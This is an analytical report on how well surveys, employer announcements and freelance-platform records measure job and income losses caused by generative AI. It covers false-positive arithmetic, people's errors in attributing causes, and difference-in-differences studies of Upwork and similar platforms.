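Even a survey that everyone answered would contain mistakes. People misread questions, tick the wrong box, misjudge why they lost a job or click through without reading. If the loss is rare, these mistakes can outnumber the true reports. The relationship is

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a real AI job loss who say yes, and the false-positive rate is the share of people without one who say yes. Suppose that 0.5% of workers have really lost a job to AI, that all of them say so, and that 2.5% of everyone else says yes by mistake. The share answering yes would be 0.5% + (99.5% × 2.5%), or about 3%. About five out of six yes answers would be wrong, and the survey's estimate would be about six times the true share.

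The same false-positive rate would barely change the Society of Authors' result, turning a true 34% into 36%. Mistaken answers are mainly a problem for surveys of the general workforce, and non-response for surveys of trades.

The table shows the true share of people with a loss that Dixon's 3% would imply at different false-positive rates, if everyone with a real loss reported it. The last column converts that share into a number of people, based on roughly 160 million employed Americans.

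| False-positive rate | True share behind an observed 3% | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 4.6 million |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.2 million |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.6 million |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.8 million |
| 3% | 0% | 0 |

Nobody has measured the rate of mistaken answers to Dixon's question, and rates for other questions vary enormously. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner examined a panel of Americans who stated their citizenship in 2010 and again in 2012. Of those who first said they were citizens, 0.1% later said they were not. These 20 people had probably ticked the wrong box. Only 85 people said both times that they were not citizens, so the probable mistakes made up nearly a fifth of the apparent non-citizens in 2012. In a sample of 1,250, an error rate of 0.1% would produce about one false yes, too few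 to undermine Dixon's result.

Citizenship is an easier question than whether someone lost a job to AI, though. A closer comparison is the Norwegian survey, in which about 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched the official records. The share who had applied was 8.5% in both the survey and the records, so the errors must have roughly cancelled out, with about 1% of respondents wrongly saying yes and about 1% wrongly saying no. If only 0.5% of respondents had really lost a job to AI, the same rate of wrong yes answers could not be cancelled out, because at most 0.5% of respondents could wrongly say no.

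Dixon's respondents had also chosen to join an online panel, and such panels can attract people who answer carelessly to collect a reward. When Pew Research Center asked members of an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of adults under 30 said yes. YouGov, which ran Dixon's survey, has had trouble with rare answers before. In a poll it ran for The Economist, one in five young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was a myth, a result that Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls almost certainly wrong. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of screening out such respondents and found that one, matching respondents to voter records, increased error by removing genuine people.

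About as many of Dixon's respondents answered "not sure" as "yes". Either random clicking or honest uncertainty would produce that pattern. The survey can also miss people, because some workers lose a job to AI without knowing it. If the true share were 3%, and half of those affected and 1.5% of everyone else said yes, the survey would again show about 3%, but about half of the "yes" answers would be mistaken.

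### Checking the 3% against a head count

One way to test a survey result about something rare is to convert it into a number of people and look for those people in other evidence. For example, surveys had seemed to show that Americans used guns in self-defence millions of times a year. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, David Hemenway compared this claim with other evidence in 1997, found it invalid and attributed it to false positives.

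Dixon's 3% represents about 4.8 million people, or 3.2 to 6.4 million given the sampling error of about one percentage point. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Dixon's 4.8 million is 23 times that count. If the bank's count were complete, only one or two of the 38 respondents who make up Dixon's 3% would have answered correctly.

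The bank's count is incomplete because it includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. A small firm that replaces its bookkeeper with software makes no announcement, and a large one may call its layoffs restructuring. The periods also differ by a few months. Companies may also name AI when the real reason is different, which would make the count too high.

Lichtenberg points out that the count also misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. These omissions matter for measuring displacement but explain little of this gap, because nobody loses a job when an employer freezes hiring or leaves a vacancy unfilled. Most of the missing 4.6 million would have to be people whose employers never publicly blamed AI, or people who answered the survey wrongly.

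If AI was the main cause of 1% of the roughly 80 million layoffs and discharges in Dixon's period, as Gallup's result suggests, it caused about 800,000 job losses. That is four times the companies' count and a sixth of Dixon's, and it matches the table's figure for a false-positive rate of 2.5%. This estimate is also rough, because Gallup asked only people who were still out of work. Follow-up interviews with Dixon's 38, asking when each job ended and what software now does the work, would show how many had misread the question or clicked carelessly.

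## Whether workers and employers can tell what caused a loss

A respondent who reads the question carefully and answers honestly can still be wrong about why she lost work. Suppose a translator's income fell from £30,000 to £24,000 in a year. She knows both figures from her accounts, but she doesn't know what she would have earned without AI. If a large client was about to close anyway, she might have earned only £26,000, in which case AI cost her £2,000 rather than £6,000.

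Experiments on other topics provide the most direct tests of whether people can make such estimates. When people receive a training course, a cash prize or an AI tool at random, researchers can measure its effect and compare that with the effect people believe it had.

### Trainees judging their own training

In the late 1980s the US government ran an experiment on its main training programme for disadvantaged workers, under the Job Training Partnership Act. Researchers at 16 sites randomly assigned 20,601 applicants, usually about two-thirds to the programme and the rest to a control group. About 18 months later, interviewers asked the trainees whether the programme had helped them get a job or perform better at work. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006) compared their answers with estimates of the programme's effect on each trainee.

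Nobody can observe what a particular trainee would have earned without the training, so Smith and colleagues estimated the gains from training in two ways. First, they estimated the programme's effect on different subgroups and checked whether trainees in the groups that gained most were also the most likely to say it had helped. Second, they assumed that training left people's earnings rank unchanged, so a trainee who earned more than 60% of the other trainees would also have earned more than 60% of the control group if she had been in it. They took her gain to be the difference between her earnings and those of the control-group member at the same rank. With both methods, they found little relationship between the trainees' answers and the estimated gains.

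The answers still followed a pattern. Trainees were more likely to credit the programme if their earnings had risen since before it began, and their answers also varied with the type of training. Smith and colleagues compare the trainees to "lay scientists". Some seem to have compared their earnings before and after the programme, without allowing for how often people out of work find a job anyway. Others may have relied on a theory, for example that an expensive course must do more good than a cheap one.

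A translator could make the same mistakes. She might compare this year's income with her income before ChatGPT and attribute the whole difference to AI. Or she might reason that because software can now translate and she has lost work, the software must be the cause.

The trainees' answers may look less accurate than they were because the trainees were counting benefits that don't appear in earnings, or that they expected later. The question also allowed only yes or no, and each trainee's "true" gain was itself an estimate. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, made the same comparison for two more experiments. They again found essentially no relationship between participants' answers and estimated gains in the National Supported Work Demonstration. They found a modest positive relationship in Connecticut's Jobs First programme, particularly among older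 participants, and suspected that the wording of the question explained the better result. People may therefore know more about causes than their answers to most survey questions show.

### Losers imagining that they had won

The trainees judged something they had received, whereas respondents to harm surveys judge something they think they have lost. McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, questioned both winners and losers of a business-plan competition in which winners received an average of $50,000 each. He asked losers to suppose that they had won, and winners to suppose that they had lost. They then estimated the percent chance that they would be running a firm, how many employees it would have, and its monthly sales. Because the competition was also an experiment, he could compare their answers with the real effect of winning.

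The losers were reasonably accurate about how much a prize would have raised their chances of running a firm. This may not have taken much insight, since the true effect was close to the largest possible. But they greatly overestimated how much the prize would have helped their firms grow. Winners overestimated both effects. The entrants' answers also did not correctly identify which groups benefited most from winning.

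So the losers were better at judging whether the prize mattered than how much it mattered. If people who blame AI are similar, their answers about whether they lost work are more reliable than their estimates of how much money they lost. The average loss of £34,900 that British photographers reported would then be doubtful even without the arithmetic problems in its publication.

A translator does have an advantage over the losers in McKenzie's study, because she can remember working before generative AI existed, whereas they had to imagine having won the prize.

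### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Having worked both with and without AI doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI.

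The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced that time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts, who predicted even larger reductions of 39% and 38%.

The developers could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts of task length correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. But they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Similarly, the translator may know exactly how much she earned each year and still misjudge how much of the change was due to AI.

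The 19% slowdown is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) describes a second experiment, which the team started in August 2025. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten developers from the first experiment and 4% less among 47 new recruits. Both estimates were so imprecise that a slowdown remained possible. The true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

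METR's staff had expected the numbers from their earlier experiment to change. In an August 2025 note on how they communicate results, they considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown (METR, 2025). When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the survey didn't measure their actual speed (METR, 2026). METR's own employees reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment.

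Researchers are also losing their comparison group of people who work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which all participants used AI and were randomly assigned either the newer model Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This result is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how participants would have done without AI, which is the situation a harm survey asks respondents to imagine.

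People other than programmers also overestimate how much time AI saves them. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), an experiment with 1,237 people, participants predicted that AI would make simple mental tasks significantly faster, but it made no difference to how long they took. They did not make this mistake about help from another person. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) puts the expected saving at 55.7 seconds per task and the actual saving at 7.5 seconds. Participants who had already tried a task with AI were less likely to agree that working alone was faster.

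All these experiments measured time, so they don't show that people misjudge why they lost income. A client may cancel a translator's commission because she wrongly expects a chatbot to save her a week. The translator would be right to blame AI for the cancellation, even if the client then spent two weeks repairing the chatbot's work.

### Incomes that were already falling

Comparing income before and after ChatGPT is particularly misleading in occupations where pay was already falling. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for British writers, has commissioned several surveys of authors' earnings. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, carried out the more recent ones. Among authors who spent most of their working time writing, median earnings from writing were £12,330 in 2006, £11,000 in 2013, £10,497 in 2018 and £7,000 in 2022, a fall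 of about 60% after inflation. The authors answered before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused any of this fall.

Suppose an author earned £7,000 in 2022 and £6,000 in 2024. If she compares the two years, she will think she has lost £1,000. How much of that loss AI caused depends on what she would have earned in 2024 without it.

| What would have happened without AI | Her income in 2024 without AI | Loss caused by AI |
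|---|---|---|
| Income stays at its 2022 level | £7,000 | £1,000 |
| Income keeps falling at the average rate for 2006–2022 (3.5% a year) | £6,520 | £520 |
| Income keeps falling at the faster rate for 2018–2022 (9.6% a year) | £5,720 | None; she earns £280 more than expected |
| Income recovers half of what it lost between 2018 and 2022 | £8,750 | £2,750 |

The last row is a real possibility, because the 2018–2022 period included the COVID-19 pandemic and some of the fall may have been temporary. The author can't tell from her accounts which row is right, and neither could a researcher with only the four medians. The medians are also imperfect, because different authors replied each time and many of those invited did not reply.

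Collett found that 39% of British novelists said generative AI had reduced their income, but their profession's typical income had already been falling for at least 16 years. Some of the 39% may have blamed AI for a decline that would have continued without it. Others could point to something specific, such as an imitation of their book on sale under their own name, and the earlier decline is no reason to doubt them.

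Comparisons over time can also hide losses. The Belgian survey asked translators about causes only if their turnover had fallen, so it would have missed a translator whose turnover rose 5% but would have risen 20% without AI.

Translators also have to work out which technology caused a loss. Google began using neural networks for translation in 2016, and agencies were paying people to correct machine output long before ChatGPT. A translator who says that generative AI took her work may be describing the effects of an older translation program. This hardly matters for a forecast about AI in general, because both are AI. It matters more for research that treats ChatGPT's release as the start of AI's effects, since some of translators' income losses may predate it.

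### Blaming the wrong cause

People may also overlook machines altogether when judging what caused a loss. In 2016, interviewers for the American National Election Studies asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. Only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Trade and immigration dominated that year's election campaign, although economists have since found that industrial robots had reduced employment and wages.

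The same survey suggests that some workers were blaming foreigners for pressure from automation. People in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration. This was true even after researchers controlled for education, income, party, imports in the person's industry and the number of immigrants living nearby. It was also true of people in jobs that face little foreign competition, such as teachers and restaurant servers.

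This evidence is indirect. The interviewers asked about policy, not about why anyone had lost a job, and a teacher might oppose a trade agreement because it would hurt her neighbours. The risk scores were also predictions about future automation. But the results give good reason not to assume that workers who blame AI are always exaggerating, since many people in 2016 may have understated the role of automation.

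The bias may since have reversed. AI is now constantly in the news, and executives publicly predict that it will eliminate jobs. A worker whose employer mentions only "restructuring" may suspect AI because it is the explanation she has heard most often, just as a worker in 2016 suspected trade. This could account for some of the 31% of respondents in Resume Genius's poll who suspected AI without confirmation. A pollster could check by showing a random half of respondents a news story about AI layoffs before asking the question.

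Surveys can undercount layoffs influenced by AI when employers don't tell workers that it played a part. Only 1% of the laid-off workers in Gallup's survey named AI as the main reason, but some may not have known about its role. The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk* describes one influence they could easily have missed, which is how often they used AI themselves. Gallup estimated that technology workers who used AI less than monthly had about an 18% chance of being laid off, compared with 6% for those who used it more often.

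People who use AI may get more done, so their employers need fewer other workers. That would be displacement, although a worker who lost her job this way might never have seen software do any of her work. Or managers may prefer employees who seem enthusiastic about AI. Gallup's analysts controlled for age, education and industry, but AI users may also be better at their jobs or more secure in them for reasons the survey did not cover.

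### Employers' explanations of their own layoffs

Employers should know more than their workers about why they cut jobs. But their public explanations are also self-reports, which they may word with investors, customers and remaining staff in mind.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off people find new work, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. According to Lichtenberg, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, and for only 1,265 in October. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts November's total at 75,321, and *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) gives AI's share as 28%, or about 21,000.

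The May total was 30 times October's, but AI surely did not displace 30 times as many people. The totals swing so much partly because a single large company can dominate a month. In November, Procter & Gamble said it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for much of both figures. If so, the November count includes jobs that will still exist for several years.

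Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 AI layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total since 2023 had reached 214,218 by the end of November, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The similar totals don't independently confirm each other, because both organisations count what companies announce. If companies exaggerate AI's role, both totals will be too high.

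Employers and workers also disagree less than the headlines suggest. The Spokesman-Review describes a "disconnect" between the 1% of laid-off workers who blamed AI and the 40% of job cuts that companies attributed to it, but these are percentages of different totals. The 40% is a share of the roughly 97,000 announced cuts that Challenger counted in May, whereas the official figure for all layoffs and discharges was 1.9 million in March. If May's total was similar, the 38,579 cuts that employers attributed to AI were about 2% of all layoffs and discharges, even in a record month.

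The 中财网 report gives 142,393 AI-attributed job cuts from January through November. That is about 0.7% of American layoffs and discharges over the same months, at 1.9 million a month. The comparison is rough because employers can carry out some announced cuts without laying anyone off, such as by not replacing people who retire. Still, both workers and employers attribute only around 1% of American layoffs to AI.

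Workers and employers could both be wrong about what caused a loss. Companies may overstate AI's role because efficiency sounds better to investors than weak sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a mismatch between employers' explanations and labour market data. Companies can also mean something other than displacement when they blame AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April 2026 that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, but AI has not taken over their work if nobody needed that work done.

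Other companies may understate AI's role, especially during a recession. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. For example, a company might install AI accounting software in 2026 but keep all ten of its bookkeepers until a recession in 2028, when it dismisses four. The manager and the bookkeepers would probably all blame the recession. But if sales recover in 2029 and the company still needs only six bookkeepers, then AI displaced the other four, and the recession only determined when they lost their jobs.

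Goldman Sachs's own model suggests that layoff announcements miss much of AI's effect on employment. As of June 2026, the bank's economists estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, while the announced layoffs in their count average only about 5,000 a month. The two figures measure different things over different periods. The model's estimate can include jobs that companies never filled, and it subtracts any that AI created. The economists also have to assume what employment would have been without AI, so they face the same difficulty as the translator, although they have more data.

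### When an attribution is credible

The best evidence that AI caused a loss is that the loss is hard to explain any other way. Suppose a client pays Anna £900 every quarter to translate a report, which takes her 30 hours. This quarter the client sends her a machine translation and offers £400 to correct it, which takes 16 hours. The client still publishes the report and has not found a cheaper translator. Anna can see the machine's draft, and her invoices show that she earned £500 less.

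She can work out how much of the loss came from displacement. The software saved 14 hours of human work, worth £420 at her old rate of £30 an hour. The remaining £80 comes from being paid £25 an hour instead of £30 for the 16 hours she did work. A survey with only a yes-or-no question about lost income would not separate the two parts.

Anna lost £500 on this report, but her loss for the year may be different. She may be able to sell the 14 hours she now has free to someone else. Cheaper translation might also lead the client to translate documents that it used to leave in English, and to pay Anna to correct those too. She can therefore be confident about what caused the change in this job and still be unsure how AI has affected her income overall.

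Some literary translators in CEATL's survey had been asked to correct machine translations. They may not have lost ordinary translation jobs, because some clients might not otherwise have paid for a human translation. The case for a loss is most convincing when the same client previously paid the same translator for the same kind of text. Similarly, an illustrator has good grounds for blaming AI if a publisher replaces her cover with a generated image in the book's next edition.

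Workers' explanations for a loss are much less reliable when a client stops contacting them. Anna might suspect a chatbot, but the client could have hired a cheaper translator or cancelled the project. Falling book sales are even harder to explain, because thousands of readers make separate decisions and none tells the author why. The Australian authors seem to have recognised this, since they were less sure about lost opportunities than about attempts to cut their fees.

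Employers' explanations can also be specific or vague. Human Resources Director reports that Challenger's firm and Lightcast, a labour market data company, say a layoff plan must name the work AI changes. Employees can't check a statement about "AI-driven efficiency" in the way they can check a specific claim. For example, if a manager says that software now answers 60% of customers' emails and that the company is therefore closing one of its two shifts, employees can check whether the software does this and whether the company later hires people to answer the emails again.

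Harm surveys could use these differences. Resume Genius did this in part by separating respondents whose employers had told them about automation from those who only suspected it. A trade association could go further and ask what the client used to buy, what it buys now, and how the respondent knows that AI was involved. It could then publish documented losses separately from suspected ones.

The documented share would probably underestimate harm, because it would depend on clients disclosing their use of AI. CEATL's survey showed that some clients don't mention AI even to the translators they pay to correct its output, and clients have even less reason to mention it to translators they no longer hire.

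## What freelance platforms recorded after generative AI arrived

A client who replaces a translator with a chatbot may never tell her, but if he used to hire translators on a website such as Upwork, the site's records will show that he has stopped. Several groups of researchers have used such records to measure how demand for writing, translation, design and programming changed after the release of generative AI tools. This method doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about what caused a loss, but researchers need a comparison group of freelancers to estimate what would have happened without AI.

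Any early effect of AI should also be easier to see on a platform than in ordinary employment, because a client can stop posting jobs at any time. Brookings points out that permanent contracts are slow to change and that a salaried job mixes many tasks, such as meetings and emails, which early AI could take over only in part.

### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose that writers on a platform earned an average of $200 a month before ChatGPT's release and $186 a month afterwards, a fall of 7%. AI may not have caused all of it, since clients might also have been short of money. A researcher therefore looks at freelancers whose work ChatGPT cannot do, such as audio producers, and finds that their average earnings fell from $300 to $294, or 2%. If writers' earnings would also have fallen by 2% without ChatGPT, AI caused the rest:

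effect of AI = change in exposed group − change in comparison group = −7% − (−2%) = −5 percentage points.

The method compares only changes, so the audio producers' higher starting earnings don't bias the result. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession, also cancels out.

With thousands of freelancers and many months of data, researchers make the same subtraction with a regression. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used this equation:

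Yᵢₜ = β(Postₜ × Tᵢ) + Xᵢₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the outcome for freelancer i in month t, such as her earnings. Tᵢ is 1 if she works in an exposed occupation and 0 if she doesn't, and Postₜ is 1 in the months after the release and 0 before it. The product Tᵢ × Postₜ is 1 only for exposed freelancers after the release, so its coefficient β is the estimated effect of AI. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between freelancers, such as talent, and δₜ accounts for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Xᵢₜ stands for other recorded information about the freelancer at that time, such as her average rating, and εᵢₜ for everything else that affects the outcome.

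The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. In the example, if writers' earnings would have fallen by 6% anyway because companies were already cutting their budgets for blog posts, AI caused a loss of only 1 percentage point, not 5.

Researchers can't test this assumption directly, because they can't observe 2023 without ChatGPT. Instead, they check whether the two groups moved together before the release. They estimate the gap between the groups for each month, and the gaps before the release should be close to zero. Hui and colleagues found similar trends in both groups before the release and a growing gap after it. The similar earlier trends make the assumption more believable, but the groups could still have separated in 2023 for a reason unrelated to AI.

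Researchers can also run a placebo test, which looks for an effect at a time when there shouldn't be one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2021, a year before its actual release, and found no significant effect. If writing jobs always fell around Christmas, the test should have shown a drop that year too.

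### The first year after ChatGPT

The best-known platform results describe the first months after ChatGPT's release, when the tools were much weaker than they are now. Hui and colleagues used the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare people in writing, editing and proofreading with freelancers in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writing and editing group's monthly jobs fell by an estimated 2% and earnings by 5.2%.

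They then repeated the analysis for designers, artists and image editors, using the 2022 releases of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The estimates were almost identical, with 2.1% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings. A coincidental slump among writers in late 2022 could explain the first result but not the second, which covers different workers and begins more than half a year earlier.

The result for writers' earnings is less certain than the result for jobs. The Xᵢₜ in the equation includes each freelancer's past income and number of past jobs. When Hui and colleagues left such information out, the estimated fall in earnings shrank to 3.5%, too imprecise an estimate to rule out no effect. Liu and colleagues avoid these variables in their main analysis because AI may have changed them too. If ChatGPT lowered a writer's past income, adjusting for that income can hide part of the effect or distort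 it.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted the jobs that clients posted on a leading global freelance platform. Postings for writing and coding fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to postings for jobs needing manual-intensive skills. Postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived, according to a summary of their results in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026).

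Liu and colleagues found a similar fall in postings. They collected data from September 2021 to August 2023 from a leading freelancing platform, where clients label each job with the skills it needs, and sorted the jobs into 1,082 "submarkets" with similar labels. In the submarkets closest to what language models can do, postings fell by about 20% relative to the others. (They report 22.1%, but that figure is a difference between logarithms, which corresponds to a fall of about 20%.)

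Liu and colleagues found no significant effect of image generators on image-related work, which conflicts with both Hui's and Demirci's results. The three studies used different platforms and methods, so each result could be correct for its own data. The evidence that illustrators and designers lost work in this period is therefore weaker than the evidence that writers did.

The studies also disagree about programmers. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) followed freelancers on a popular platform from May 2022 to October 2023. After ChatGPT's release, translators' work and earnings fell, while web developers' rose. Among eleven other fields they studied, those that relied on producing text tended to lose, and those that needed more problem-solving, such as software development and project management, tended to gain. Demirci and colleagues, by contrast, found that postings for coding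 work fell. Both findings could be true if clients posted fewer programming jobs but larger ones, or if the two platforms attract different clients.

Qiao and colleagues explain the gains and losses with a model in which each occupation has an "inflection point", when AI becomes good enough for clients to manage without freelancers. Until then, improvements in AI help freelancers by making them faster. After that, each further improvement reduces their work. To test this, the researchers compared the effects of the original ChatGPT and its successor, GPT-4. Some fields went from gains to losses, and none moved in the opposite direction.

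The model predicts this, but the test is weak because GPT-4 appeared less than four months after ChatGPT, and 13 fields are too few to show that losses never turn into gains. If the model is right, a freelancer who truthfully said in 2023 that AI had brought her more work could still have lost work by 2026.

Beginners and experienced freelancers in the same field can also have opposite experiences. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises work by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand fell for writing and translation, most sharply for short jobs. In fields where AI complements human work, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices. A survey of machine-learning programmers could therefore find many who gained work and many who lost it, and both groups could be right to attribute the change to AI.

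### More freelancers bidding for each job

A translator can lose work to AI even if none of her own clients uses it. On the platform Liu and colleagues studied, freelancers bid for jobs that clients post. In the exposed submarkets, postings fell by 20% and bids by about 15%, so more freelancers competed for each remaining job. For example, if 100 jobs with 1,000 bids became 80 jobs with 850 bids, the chance of any one bid winning would fall from 10% to 9.4%.

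How much competition rose is uncertain. In this example, bids per job rise by 6%, but Liu and colleagues estimate a rise of about 15%. The difference probably comes from how they treat submarkets with very few jobs in a month. Demirci and colleagues also found that competition increased.

Freelancers may keep bidding partly because AI saves them time too. If a writer can finish an article in half the time, a bid may be worth making even if it is less likely to win. *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, uses the term "adoption bind" for their reliance on the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them.

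Others moved into programming, where ChatGPT could help them write code and the average job was worth $345, compared with $239 for other jobs. Liu and colleagues found that freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT and had bid only in exposed submarkets saw their monthly earnings fall by 11.6% relative to freelancers who had bid only in the other submarkets. Those who stayed in exposed submarkets without moving towards programming lost 20.8%, while those who did move had no significant loss.

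This doesn't show that the others could have avoided their losses by learning to program. Freelancers with top ratings were more likely to move into programming, and they might have coped better than the rest whatever they did. A freelancer who makes the move also doesn't create a new programming job. If she wins a contract that another freelancer would have had, that freelancer bears the loss instead.

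### What the records show up to 2026

Liu and colleagues had only nine months of data after ChatGPT's release. They suggested the market might fall sharply and then recover as freelancers and clients adapted. On Upwork, the most exposed freelancers had not recovered by early 2026.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They gave each freelancer an exposure score based on her field, rather than sorting freelancers into two groups. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed fields, which were types of translation, fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed fields. In the last four quarters of the data, the difference was 9.6%.

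The 7.0% is the difference between freelancers at the two ends of the exposure scale. The average freelancer in the sample has less than a third of the highest exposure score, so the same calculation implies an average loss of about 2%.

A long period also makes the parallel-trends assumption harder to believe. Translators and audio producers may well have faced similar conditions for six months after November 2022, but over more than three years many other things could have affected one group and not the other. One would expect the effect to grow as AI improves and more clients use it, but the comparison cannot prove that AI caused the whole increase in 2025 and 2026.

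Siddiq and Zhang also asked what makes clients choose one freelancer over another. For each quarter, they built a model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer gets, using her self-description, her education and work history, her reputation on the site, and her hourly rate. They measured how much each of these four contributes by comparing predictions with and without it and averaging the difference over every combination of the other three. This average is called a Shapley value.

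In the most exposed fields, the combined contribution of self-description, work history and reputation to predicted demand fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed fields, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. The decline is partly arithmetic, because the four contributions add up to predicted demand, and demand fell. Falling demand can't explain the increase for price. Siddiq and Zhang suspect that clients see less reason to pay for experience because they expect AI to bring weaker freelancers' work closer to the standard of stronger ones.

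If so, work should also have moved from higher-priced freelancers to lower-priced ones. In the last four quarters, the amount of work going to higher-priced freelancers relative to lower-priced ones fell 7.9% more in the most exposed fields than in unexposed fields. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the estimate was 3.2%, which was too imprecise to rule out no change.

One weakness is that Siddiq and Zhang saw each freelancer's hourly rate only as it stood in March 2026. Suppose Anna, the translator whose agency cut her rate from £30 to £24, also lowered her rate on Upwork and kept her clients there. She would appear in the data as someone who had always charged the lower rate, and her success in keeping clients would look like clients moving to cheaper translators. Siddiq and Zhang report that each freelancer's rate varies little over time compared with the differences between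 freelancers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Data on job postings also run into 2026. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients post on Upwork. They all work for OpenAI or Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in concluding that AI and freelancers complement each other. Even so, they report that postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025.

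Content writing's share of Upwork postings continued to fall, from 1.84% in the first half of 2025 to 1.27% in the first half of 2026, a drop of about 31%. Art and illustration's share fell by about 11%. Video and animation gained 1.38 percentage points and reached almost 10% of all postings.

Web development lost 1.98 percentage points, more than any other category. Qiao and colleagues found gains in this field in 2023, so it may have passed its inflection point as AI became better at programming. But mobile development gained 2.27 points over the same year, so clients may instead have wanted more apps and fewer websites. Chin and colleagues did not use a comparison group, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

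A category's share of postings can also rise while its number of postings falls, if total postings fall faster. If a platform's postings fall from 1,000 to 800 and its video postings fall from 100 to 90, video's share rises from 10% to about 11%. Upwork's total postings fell between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of the categories that gained share in that period may have shrunk.

Chin and colleagues compared ChatGPT use with changes in the share of postings across 63 categories. In 43 of them, the share fell where people use ChatGPT heavily or rose where they use it less. The other 20 showed the opposite. Roughly half would fit the pattern by chance, so heavy ChatGPT use is a useful but unreliable guide to which freelancers are losing work.

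AI also created work on the platform. Clients offered budgets about 52% higher for fixed-price jobs that involved AI than for other jobs in the same category and month. When they hired by the hour for AI jobs, they bought about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. These jobs could be examples of the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks raise the demand for labour again. But they are little help to freelancers who lack the skills to do them, such as a copywriter who can't connect a chatbot to a company's website.

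### Why 21%, 5% and 2% can all be right

The main estimates look inconsistent until one sees what each of them measured.

| Study | Platform and period | Outcome | Who was compared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | Jobs and earnings per freelancer | Writers with less affected occupations | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | A leading global platform, to eight months after ChatGPT | Job postings | Writing and coding with manual-intensive work | −21% |
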